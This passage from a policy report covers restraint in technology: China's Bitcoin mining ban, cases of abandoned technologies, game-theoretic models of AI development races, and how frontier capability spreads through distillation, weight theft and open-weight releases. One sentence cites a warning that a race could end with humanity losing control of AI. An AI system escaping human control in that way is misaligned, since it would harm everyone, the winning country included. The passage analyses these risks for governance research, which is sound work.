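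China's ban on Bitcoin mining is the best measured of the three cases. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose records many computers keep jointly. Miners, who own specialised machines, compete to find a number that entitles them to add the next batch of payments to the records, and the winner receives new bitcoins. The network's *hashrate* is the number of guesses all the machines make per second, measured in exahashes (10¹⁸ guesses) per second. Anyone can estimate it from public records, but those records don't show where the machines are. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance gets locations from mining pools, groups of miners who share their winnings.

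Chinese authorities ordered miners to stop in mid-2021. Estimates of China's share of world mining run as follows:

| Date | China's share | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% | Cambridge |
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% | Cambridge |
| July and August 2021 | about 0% | Cambridge |
| September 2021 | 22.3% | Cambridge |
| January 2022 | 21.1% | Cambridge |
| Late 2025 | 14.1% | Hashrate Index |
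| Mid-2026 | 12.2% | Hashrate Index |

Rauchs (2021) found in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* that China's share of bitcoin mining had fallen a long way before the ban. His data came from four pools with about 37% of the network's computing power. The ban immediately reduced world hashrate, which dropped by 38% in June 2021. In *Geographic shift*, Rauchs (2021) took the size of the drop as a sign that Chinese miners had all switched off together.

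The reported zero was misleading, though. Miners are unlikely to have found or built hidden sites for more than a fifth of the world's capacity in September alone. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (*Bitcoin mining*, 2022) thinks it more likely that many had kept mining through the summer, using foreign internet addresses to hide their location, and switched to Chinese ones once they felt safer. The Centre says underground miners drew electricity from off-grid sources and spread their machines over many small sites.

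Other miners moved their machines abroad. The American share of world hashrate rose from 16.8% in April 2021 to 35.4% in August. Total hashrate had almost fully recovered by December and reached a new high in February 2022. The ban more than halved China's share, at least for a time, but it set back the network as a whole by only about half a year.

The more recent estimates come from Luxor, a company that sells services to miners, and may not be comparable with Cambridge's. Hashrate Index's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2025) ranked China third in the world. Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) still ranked it third in mid-2026, with about 115 exahashes per second. That is roughly three times what Cambridge's figures imply for January 2022, and close to the world total in August 2021. Machines have become more efficient since then, so the number of hidden machines has probably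 grown much less than the hashrate.

Many miners moved from China to Kazakhstan, which had 18% of world hashrate in August 2021. The government then raised taxes on mining, rationed electricity and pursued unregistered miners. By mid-2026 the country's hashrate had fallen by almost half from its peak, to about 15 exahashes per second, while the world total had multiplied. Power cuts also contributed to the decline, but a government that controls the electricity supply can evidently make mining unattractive.

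A fall in the price of bitcoin can also shrink the network. The price fell by about half between October 2025 and mid-2026, and Philpot attributes most of the network's 12% decline from its peak to that fall. Owners switched off their least efficient machines without being ordered to, and some turned their sites over to AI, which paid better.

### Why some restrictions held

The table compares the cases on five features that might explain the results.

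| Technology | Private gain from defecting | Capable actors | Visibility | Chokepoint | Substitute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Scientific priority | A small community of laboratories | High, because researchers publish | Research funders | Safer experiments |
| Heritable gene editing | Fame, few customers | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until somebody announces a birth | Medical licences | Embryo screening |
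| Biological weapons | Uncertain military advantage | Dozens of states | Low | None | Other weapons |
| CFCs | Small once replacements existed | A few large producers | High, from air samples | Chemical factories | Good replacements |
| Strong encryption | Privacy and sales | Any skilled programmer | Low | None once the code was public | Only weak encryption |
| File sharing | Free music | Tens of millions of users | Partial | Napster's servers, later none | Legal streaming, years later |
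| Bitcoin mining | Varies with the price | Many machine owners | Partial, through power use | Electricity supply | Mining in another country |

CFCs had every feature that helps a restriction work and strong encryption had none, which fits the success of the restrictions on CFCs and the failure of those on encryption. But there are too few cases to say how much each feature matters, especially as the features tend to occur together. For example, a product that only a few large factories can make is usually also easy to monitor.

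A chokepoint can also disappear. Napster's central servers were a chokepoint, but closing them encouraged people to build file-sharing networks without central servers. Chemical companies, by contrast, had no way to make CFCs without factories. A restriction on a chokepoint is therefore more likely to last if physics or cost makes the chokepoint necessary than if a designer chose it for convenience.

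Substitutes make restrictions easier to accept because people give up less. This is partly why members of the Montreal Protocol could agree to move from halving CFCs to banning them. But a substitute can also defeat a restriction's purpose, as when Chinese cryptocurrency miners moved to Kazakhstan after China banned mining. Whether that ban succeeded depends on whether it aimed to end mining in China or reduce it worldwide.

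### The wider record and the cases nobody remembers

Researchers have looked for restraint in many more technologies. AI Impacts defines a *resisted technological temptation* in its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* as a case in which an actor could have expected to capture substantial value from a technology but held back because of harms that would not directly affect that actor. It has studied three candidates in detail, with very rough estimates of what people gave up:

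- Geoengineering, here meaning the cooling of the planet by scattering particles in the upper atmosphere. It might be worth $1–10 trillion a year by mid-century and cost a thousandth as much, but opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even small experiments.
- Nuclear power, which many countries restricted at a cost of $1–10 billion and 1,000–10,000 lives a year.
- Challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. They might have brought forward the COVID-19 vaccines by more than a month, and AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* puts the loss at over $1 trillion and at least 100,000 lives.

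In all three cases, social norms were powerful, particularly when regulators enforced them. A drug company that infected volunteers without permission would have risked being fined and losing its place in the medical community. Regulators were cautious partly because people blame them for approvals that go wrong and give them little credit for those that go well. Restrictions on use also slowed development. Until about 1970, each doubling of the world's nuclear capacity reduced the cost of a plant by a constant fraction. Regulation and public opposition then led companies to build fewer plants, so they learned less from building them and nuclear power stayed expensive.

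AI Impacts acknowledges that the people who held back might not have gained much by going ahead, which is the main weakness of this evidence. Nuclear power makes the air cleaner for everyone, for example, but a power company can't charge people for that. If so, these cases show that society passes up large benefits, but they are weaker evidence that companies turn down large profits.

Matthijs Maas, an AI governance researcher, collected a broader and looser set of cases. In *Paths Untaken* (2022) he describes technologies that people delayed for decades or abandoned, including nuclear-powered aircraft, radiological "death dust" and a Soviet forerunner of the internet. He counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered, and says they abandoned most of them. The causes range from treaties and fear of accidents to bureaucratic rivalry. Investors in England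 neglected mechanised sawmills for centuries because they wrongly believed that Parliament had outlawed them. Maas has listed about 160 candidates in all, and says many still need investigation.

Some of these cases are doubtful. Maas attributes the early decline of the electric car to a preference for petrol cars, which buyers saw as more masculine and better for touring. But the batteries of the time were heavy and held little energy, which may be enough to explain the decline.

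Cases of restraint are hard to count. Weapons that were built are well documented, but one that a committee rejected may be recorded only in a footnote or a secret file, so restraint looks rarer than it was. People also drop many technologies because they don't work or aren't profitable, and counting these as restraint makes it look too common.

Suppose 100 dangerous technologies were considered. People developed 60 and dropped 40, and half of the 40 would have failed anyway. Restraint then stopped 20 of the 80 that could have succeeded, or 25%. A historian who knew of all 60 developed technologies but only 10 of the dropped ones would put the rate at 14%. Another who had the full list and counted every dropped technology as a case of restraint would put it at 40%.

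Nobody knows the real number of cases, so we can't calculate how often restriction succeeded. The record does contradict the strongest version of the claim that technological development is inevitable, because Maas found some cases in which concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure seems to have been the real reason for stopping. He thinks people restrained themselves more often than rational self-interest would predict or observers at the time expected.

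### What AI has in common with these cases

A few companies train frontier models at large sites with specialised equipment, much as a few companies made CFCs. Unlike CFC makers, though, frontier developers have no comparable replacement to sell. Monitoring would also be harder, because air samples can reveal CFC emissions but not AI training. AI Impacts points out that a data centre training a model may look much like one updating a search engine.

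Frontier AI researchers are a fairly small community, as molecular biologists were in 1974. But Berg's colleagues depended on public grants and had no products to sell, while AI researchers mostly work for companies with customers and investors. AI Impacts doubts that a taboo like the one on geoengineering research would work in a field where so many people have already built careers. According to Maas, unilateral restraint was easier for technologies that took a long time to develop, made no money along the way, belonged to a single institution or disgusted the public, and he thinks AI mostly lacks these features.

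Heritable gene editing is a closer match for AI capabilities that few customers want, such as help with designing pathogens. Professional norms and prison sentences might deter most developers from offering them. But one defector could do more harm with AI. He Jiankui's breach affected three children and their families, while AI Impacts warns that a single powerful AI system could endanger the whole world. In that case, even a restriction as effective as those on nuclear power would not be enough.

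A treaty restricting military AI would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, because governments can hide the work and much of it looks like legitimate civilian research. They would also have more reason to cheat, since AI, unlike anthrax, is useful for ordinary military tasks such as planning and intelligence.

Open-weight models resemble PGP and the songs on BitTorrent, since anyone with a copy can make another. But an AI model soon falls behind newer ones, whereas a good encryption program from the 1990s could still protect a message many years later. Limits on training new models would therefore still matter to people who already have copies of older ones. Closed models are more like Napster, because users reach them through a company's servers and a court could order the company to switch them off. Many users would then turn to open-weight models, just as Napster's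 users turned to Gnutella.

AI and Bitcoin mining both need specialised chips and a lot of electricity, and owners can move the chips to a friendlier country. But each mining machine works independently, so Chinese miners lost little by spreading their machines across small hidden sites. A frontier developer that did the same would have to train its model over ordinary internet connections, which are far slower than the links inside a data centre.

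## Why competing developers find it hard to slow down

Unlike the molecular biologists of 1974, an AI developer that pauses could lose customers, so it has to guess what its rivals would do while it waited. Economists and philosophers study this problem with *race models*, mathematical models of rivals who choose between speed and safety. These models help them work out when a developer would rather continue than stop, and under some assumptions it would rather stop. The models can't forecast when advanced AI will arrive.

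### A race in which caution costs speed

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out an early model of this kind. It has four steps:

1. Each of *n* teams draws a level of capability, *c*, at random. All values between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, are equally likely.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
3. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* builds the first powerful AI, so precautions make a team less likely to win.
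4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The losers' precautions make no difference.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If another team succeeds, it gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. This ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who succeeds, to 1, where it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Skill matters more when its maximum, *µ*, is larger, because precautions can lower a team's score by at most 1. If *µ* is 10, the most capable team usually wins however careful it is.

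Armstrong and colleagues then look for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice. Suppose there are two teams, *e* is 1, *µ* is 1.5, and neither team knows its own capability or its rival's. Both start at complete safety, and one considers cutting its safety to 0.99. Its chance of winning would rise by 0.01 ÷ 1.5, or about 0.67 percentage points. But in the half of cases where it would have won anyway, it would now run a 1% risk of disaster, a loss of 0.5 points. The gain is larger than the loss, so the team makes the cut, and its rival reasons the same way.

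As safety falls, winning becomes less valuable, because more victories end in disaster. Both teams stop cutting safety at 0.75, where a better chance of winning no longer outweighs the added risk of disaster. The general formula for this level is *s* = *µ* ÷ (*e* × *n*), up to a maximum of 1. At 0.75, the winner causes a disaster 25% of the time. Each team still wins half the races, but its expected payoff has fallen from 0.5 to 0.375.

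The table gives the probability of disaster for other cases, using the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues with *µ* at 1.5.

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 33% | 30% |
| 2 | 1 | 25% | 50% | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 40% | 58% | 54% |
| 5 | 1 | 70% | 75% | 75% |

Adding teams increases the risk here because each team wins less often. A team that wins one race in five rarely suffers from its own carelessness, but each extra win is worth as much to it as before. Less enmity between teams reduces the risk because losing to a rival matters less to them.

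The effect of information is more surprising. Suppose every team knows every capability, *e* is 1, and the leader is 0.3 ahead of the second team. If the leader chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, and it would prefer a 30% chance of success to certain defeat. The leader is secure only if it cuts its safety level to 0.3, because the second team would then have to abandon all precautions to win. The risk of disaster is therefore 70%, and it would be higher in a closer race.

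However, extra teams make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal. With *e* at 0.5 and *µ* at 6, the risk is 2.1% with two teams and 0.5% with five. Capable teams can be careful and still have a good chance of winning, so only a weak winner takes risks, and the most capable of five teams is rarely weak.

In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2024) model a technology race and find that it is usually safer when rivals know each other's capabilities. Rivals may learn that the race is close, which makes them reckless, or that one of them is far ahead, which lets both be more careful. The second effect is usually larger. In the model, a small lead improves a team's chance of winning without guaranteeing victory, and races are usually more dangerous when a small lead improves that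 chance more. Whether developers should reveal their capabilities therefore depends partly on how decisive a lead in AI would be, which nobody has measured.

Armstrong and colleagues' model explains why rivals might neglect safety, but it does not include a timeline, so it cannot be used to estimate how much sooner AI would arrive as a result.

### One optimist is enough

Even developers who all want the best for the world could release something they should have kept back. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg named this problem in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). For example, several groups might each build a model that could help design pathogens, and each might honestly ask whether publishing the weights would do more good than harm. Some will overestimate the benefits. If any group can publish without the others' agreement, whether a model is released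 depends on the most optimistic group.

If each of *n* groups independently has a probability *p* of wrongly deciding to publish, the chance that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. When *p* is 5%, this is about 23% for five groups and 92% for fifty. The arithmetic is the same as for the ten-year bans discussed earlier, but here the cause is honest error, which can occur without greed or fear of a rival.

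Independence is a strong assumption. AI researchers read the same papers, move between employers and run similar safety tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all fifty groups always reached the same judgement, the chance of a wrong release would stay at 5%. The true figure is probably between 5% and 92%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg's main remedy is for each group to give weight to what the others think. If five independent groups agreed to publish only when at least three were in favour, the chance of a wrong release would fall from 23% to about 0.1%. But the same rule would sometimes block a beneficial release because only two groups favoured it. It is also harder to adopt among the thousands of people who can alter an open-weight model than among five frontier developers.

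### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

The AI race is a *prisoner's dilemma* only for some payoffs, though writers on AI often describe it as one. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither defected. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If they move at the same pace, each gets 50. If one races while the other slows down, the racer gets 80 and the other 20. A catastrophe would leave both with nothing, but there is no risk of one if both slow down.

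The table gives the expected payoffs for two levels of risk, with the first developer's payoff before its rival's. All the numbers are invented.

| Risk of catastrophe | First developer's choice | Rival slows down | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low: 10% if one races, 20% if both do | Slow down | 50, 50 | 18, 72 |
| | Race | 72, 18 | 40, 40 |
| High: 40% if one races, 60% if both do | Slow down | 50, 50 | 12, 48 |
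| | Race | 48, 12 | 20, 20 |

When the risk is low, the two developers face a prisoner's dilemma. Each gets 72 instead of 50 by racing if its rival slows down, and 40 instead of 18 if its rival races. Both therefore race and get 40 each, although they would get 50 each if both slowed down. Neither can rely much on the other's promise to slow down, because each would gain by breaking its promise.

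When the risk is high, the developers face a *stag hunt*. In the story behind the name, two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare each on their own, but a hunter who waits alone for the stag goes hungry. If its rival slows down, a developer gets 50 by slowing down too and 48 by racing, so neither has a reason to break an agreement that the other is keeping. If its rival races, a developer gets 20 by racing and 12 by slowing down. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are therefore both stable, and the outcome depends on what each developer expects of the other. With these payoffs, a developer should slow down only if it is more than 80% sure that its rival will too.

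*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) argues that AI development meets every condition for a coordination failure of the first kind, including the condition that racing is each developer's best choice whatever its rivals do. That condition is doubtful if a catastrophe would also harm the winner. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) warns that a race between the United States and China could end with humanity losing control of AI altogether, which would harm the winning country too.

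Whether developers race depends on how much risk they believe there is. The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* lets readers enter their own estimates of the chance of doom, and rivals in a real race may also disagree about it. Suppose that one developer believes the low figures in the table and the other believes the high ones. The first will race whatever happens. The second expects this and will race too, even though it thinks racing is extremely dangerous, so the less worried developer decides the outcome, as in the unilateralist's curse.

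Public statements don't show whether the companies are in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that in January 2026 Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would join it, and that Amodei agreed. A company in a stag hunt would say this, but a company in a prisoner's dilemma could say it too. It would also prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and if it intended to break the agreement, it would have every reason to sound willing.

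*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five things that make developers more likely to cooperate. One is confidence that the others will cooperate too. The other four concern the payoffs. The table below illustrates these four using the high-risk game, with each row changing one payoff by four points.

| Change to the high-risk game | Confidence needed to slow down |
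|---|---|
| None | 80% |
| Mutual restraint pays more (50 becomes 54) | 57% |
| Slowing down alone costs less (12 becomes 16) | 67% |
| Racing alone pays less (48 becomes 44) | 57% |
| Mutual racing is worse (20 becomes 16) | 67% |

A fine for breaking an agreement would lower the payoff from racing alone, and a cautious company would lose less by slowing down alone if its customers stayed loyal. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield also recommend joint research on shared safety problems and more openness to outside oversight. Large enough changes in payoffs can turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. In the low-risk game, the racer's payoff would have to fall from 72 to below 50, which would take a fine of more than 22.

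### Rivals who watch each other

In those games each developer chooses once, without seeing what the other does, but real developers can watch each other and change their minds. *Racing to Ruin* models two firms that develop AI until they decide to stop, and stopping is permanent. The danger comes from developing more powerful AI, and a disaster would end both firms' profits. If each firm immediately sees the other stop and knows that the other is rational, neither continues beyond a certain point. A firm that stops there knows that its rival will see this and stop too, so it doesn't have to rely on the rival's good faith.

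That point may still be dangerously late. Fudenberg and Koh show that two competing firms always go at least as far as a monopolist would, and a monopolist would also ignore harm to people outside the company.

The result also depends on firms noticing quickly when a rival stops. If they notice slowly, neither may ever stop, making disaster certain. The same can happen if each firm suspects that its rival might be a fanatic who would never stop. When trust is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate levels, the firms may stop at once or race until disaster, and when trust is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever. Faster detection can do harm at intermediate levels of trust, because each firm may prefer to wait until it sees the other stop.

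Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, allow firms to slow down, pause and start again. Safety research advances at a fixed speed, and there is a risk of disaster whenever the leading firm's AI is ahead of it. A firm's own progress increases its profit at a rate α, its rival's progress reduces that profit at a smaller rate β, and safety advances at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. Fudenberg and Koh summarise the danger of racing in a single number, the effective hazard, and find three cases:

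- If the effective hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent restraint is not.
- If it is between that value and (1 − *g*)α, firms may either race or keep pace with safety research.
- If it is above (1 − *g*)α, restraint is still an equilibrium but constant racing no longer is.

In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and *g* is one half, so the two boundaries are 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard of 0.9 falls between them, which puts the firms in the middle case, where the game works much like a stag hunt. A leader that slows down while its rival keeps racing ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced from the start. That loss is enough to make it race, even though both firms would be better off if they slowed down together.

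In this model, firms can sustain restraint more easily when safety research is faster, the danger is greater, or the firms are more patient. But if safety research is already far behind, the leader may race even when firms could otherwise have restrained each other, because it would lose too much by waiting for safety research to catch up.

Secrecy makes restraint harder. If firms see each other's models only after release, one can race unnoticed and keep the lead it gains. In the middle case, provided the danger never exceeds a certain level, restraint lasts only if the delay between building and releasing a model is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh therefore suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could help by revealing progress before release.

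This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that information increases danger, but the teams in their model choose only once. They can use what they learn to decide how recklessly to compete, but they can't punish a rival that breaks an agreement. Information is more useful to rivals who can still respond to it, so an openness policy might do more good if it revealed whether companies were keeping to an agreed pace than if it only showed them how close their rivals were.

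People respond to each other in experiments. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports on 338 people who played a race game in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The player who got furthest won a prize. A winner who had made unsafe choices risked losing everything, with a maximum probability of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

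The experiment's planned tests did not find the predicted effects. People made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and their general attitude to risk didn't predict their choices. Fernández Domingos and Han then explored the data and found that players tended to copy their opponents. Among players who had just played safe and were level in the race, the odds of an unsafe choice were nearly twice as high if the opponent had just made one.

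The evidence is weaker for the effect in the paper's title, that players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. It would fit the two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), in which the country that is ahead may pause from a position of strength, while the one that is behind has a reason to cut corners. The players also risked only their own winnings, so the experiment can't show how people behave when one competitor's carelessness could ruin both.

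### How much slower a common rule might be

Most models of AI races are used to compare safety levels or determine whether firms stop. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition changes the time between the first AI that automates machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, each laboratory chooses what share of its compute to spend on making AI more capable. Finishing earlier improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory destroys every laboratory's business.

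In this model, delay is useful because it gives safety research more time. A laboratory accepts another month of delay only if it reduces the danger by more than a threshold that Gan calls a hurdle. For competing laboratories, the hurdle is *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*, where *N* is the number of laboratories, *r* is the monthly rate at which they discount future income, *π* is the prize's share of everything at stake, and *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning.

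With three laboratories, *r* at 0.25%, *π* at 0.5 and *κ* at 0.075, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3%. If one rule bound all the laboratories to the same research share, the hurdle would be only *r*, or 0.25%, because no laboratory could get ahead by hurrying, and together they would bear all of the danger to their businesses, while each alone bears only a third.

| Case | Compute spent on capability research | Length of the period | Chance of catastrophe |
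|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Four or five race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three race, but a lead matters half as much | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| A common rule binds all three | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The first row is an assumption, and the other rows are calculated from it. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and chose *κ* so that competing laboratories would spend half their compute on research. The common rule's 69 months therefore depends on assuming a very dangerous race, and a research share of 0.06% would be an almost complete halt.

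If one of the three laboratories slowed to the common rule's pace on its own, the other two would reduce their research share only from 50% to 35%. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%, a reduction about a quarter as large as the rule would bring. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the laboratories would put all the rest into capability research, and the risk would still be 54%.

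Gan also finds that laboratories would slow to the common rule's pace if all of them published every discovery about capabilities immediately, because nobody could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can also read what they publish. Gan analyses a treaty between two states separately, in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026).

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, support the finding that more competitors mean more danger. In their model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety, and when the same total is split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed. They also find that above a critical market size, firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off than if nobody succeeded. Merging firms would reduce this pressure, but it would concentrate power, which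 supporters of dispersal fear.

### What nobody has measured

The chance of catastrophe matters most, and estimates of it vary enormously. When Gan lowers the assumed chance from 75% to 25%, racing is still faster than the common rule, but the gap in risk between them shrinks from 69 percentage points to 21. If the risk at full speed is below about 12%, no value of *κ* would make laboratories spend half their compute on research. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median estimates of 5 to 10%. In the two-developer game above, a risk that low would make the race a prisoner's dilemma, because a lone racer gains from racing unless its risk is above 37.5%. The 37.5% threshold depends on the invented assumption that a lone racer would take 80% of the market.

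Whether delay makes AI safer is also uncertain. Gan assumes that a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later stage by almost two thirds, a rate chosen to match another judgement by the AI Futures Project. If researchers learned nothing from the extra time, delay would only leave people exposed to dangerous systems for longer, and even a common rule would not slow development. Fudenberg and Koh likewise assume that safety research advances at a steady speed however fast firms develop AI. But researchers may need access to more capable models to learn how to make them safe.

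The value of a lead might be easier to measure, because there are records of companies' revenues and customers' decisions. The leading models changed places within days in November 2026, and many customers can switch to a better model. This suggests that a short lead is worth less now than it would be in a race with a single winner. But a company whose AI could speed up its own research might be able to turn a short lead into a lasting one, which would be hard to predict from current sales.

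## How AI capability spreads from the leaders to everyone else

The value of a lead depends on how long it lasts. Rivals can shorten it by reading published research, hiring the leader's staff, training on its models' outputs or stealing its files. People who don't train models can wait until somebody publishes the weights of a model similar to the leader's. Better algorithms also keep reducing the compute a given capability requires.

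### Ideas and people

Rivals can sometimes reproduce a capability just from learning that it is possible. In 2024 OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Anson Ho writes in Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) that several other laboratories produced reasoning models within months, some with several times less training compute. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

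Copying still takes time and money. A follower that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in the meantime. Ho also notes that two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai), use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs. They would have little reason to if they could simply copy the leaders' methods.

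Staff who change companies take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which experiments failed. California courts generally refuse to enforce contracts that forbid people to join a competitor, so companies there can do little to stop staff from leaving. But researchers also move to the leaders. According to Ho, a junior researcher earns around $350,000 a year at OpenAI or Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. He doubts that copying and hiring help the followers much more than the leaders, who also read the followers' papers.

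### Training on another model's outputs

A follower can send a stronger model many questions and train its own model to produce similar answers, a technique usually called distillation. DeepSeek did this openly with its own reasoning model, R1, using the outputs to train smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family. R1 scored 97.3% on a set of mathematics problems and 71.5% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. After this training, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters scored 94.3% and 62.1%, and one with 1.5 billion scored 83.9% and 33.8%. The smallest model thus reached most of R1's score in mathematics but less than half its score in science.

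Distillation does not need much data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. Anthropic has accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of training on Claude's outputs, and Ho thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens of them. Ho guesses from patchy evidence that distillation can cut the compute a follower needs by a factor of several, though probably not ten. Followers must also do some of their own training by trial and error, because a model can't learn to reason in many different settings just by imitating another.

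The leaders can partly control this channel by closing suspicious accounts or offering their best models only to chosen customers, though they lose sales by doing so. American companies also want their government to regulate the practice, according to Brookings' *Why Washington fears China’s open-source AI* (2026).

### Theft and leaks

Anyone who stole the leading model's weights would have the leader's capability at once. Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting frontier AI, writes in *The Closing Window* (2026) that the largest open-weight models are about one terabyte, which takes a little over two hours to copy on a one-gigabit connection. He adds that even a developer that had deleted a dangerous model might be unable to prove to other states that no copies remained.

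In February 2023 Meta offered its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted the weights for anyone to download. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with taking confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. Thieves and victims have little reason to publicise a theft, so outsiders can't estimate how often thefts succeed.

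### How far open weights lag

Open weights spread capability most widely, since they give all of it to anyone with suitable hardware. The four-month lag mentioned earlier comes from Epoch AI's May 2026 analysis. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch took the highest-scoring open-weight model on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. It then found the latest date on which the world's best model was not significantly better than this one, and averaged the gaps between the two dates.

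The test favours open models. Because scores are uncertain, the analysts recalculated the index many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had simply required a higher score, the lag would have been six months.

Benchmarks may also make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public benchmarks with private ones, whose questions developers cannot practise on. It concludes that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI also points out that closed developers don't always release their best models, which would make the true lag even longer.

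For defenders, cyber capability matters more than a general average. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models five attempts at each of 70 short hacking tasks. Its July 2026 report, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released in February. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, released the previous November. AISI therefore puts the lag for open models at 4 to 7 months, compared with 6 to 10 months for those released between January and September 2025. It tested only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, and regards them as weaker evidence than the short tasks.

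Several others have measured the lag, including the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* gives a figure from Lyptus Research, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists two later results.

| Comparison | Lag | Estimate by |
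|---|---|---|
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| General capability of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months | yaroslavvb |
| General capability of GLM-5.2 | about 6 months | CAISI |
| Short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months | AISI |
| Long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 | just under 7 months | AISI |
| Cyber tasks, open models in general | 5.7 months | Lyptus Research, in The Decoder |
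| Cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Epoch AI |
| Furniture assembly from photographs, September 2026 | about 7 months | Epoch AI |

These estimates agree fairly well, considering how much their methods differ. Developers' own figures need more caution. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 beat two leading American models on one benchmark in the company's own tests, but Epoch AI's broader cyber index put it half a year behind.

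These figures measure how old closed models are when an open model matches them. People preparing for today's best closed model need to know how long an open model will take to match it, which may be different. When GLM-5.2 scored 51, matching a closed model 3.4 months older, the best closed model had already scored 60. The gap can also change suddenly. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* finds that Anthropic's Mythos Preview was around seven months ahead of the trend in cyber capability. Since 2023, the lag of Chinese models behind American ones has varied between 4 and 14 months, according to Epoch AI.

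Many open-weight models are too large for a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best closed models with open ones small enough to run on a single gaming GPU costing under $2,500, and found that the open models lagged by 6 to 12 months. A Qwen model with 31 billion parameters scored 53 on the Artificial Analysis index in July 2025, while OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 in December 2024. Small models are more likely to do well on benchmarks but poorly on other tasks, so the lag in ordinary use may be somewhat longer.

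### Falling compute needs

*Algorithmic efficiency* is how little compute a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, a capability that takes *C*₀ FLOP today will take

*C*(*t*) = *C*₀ ÷ *r*ᵗ

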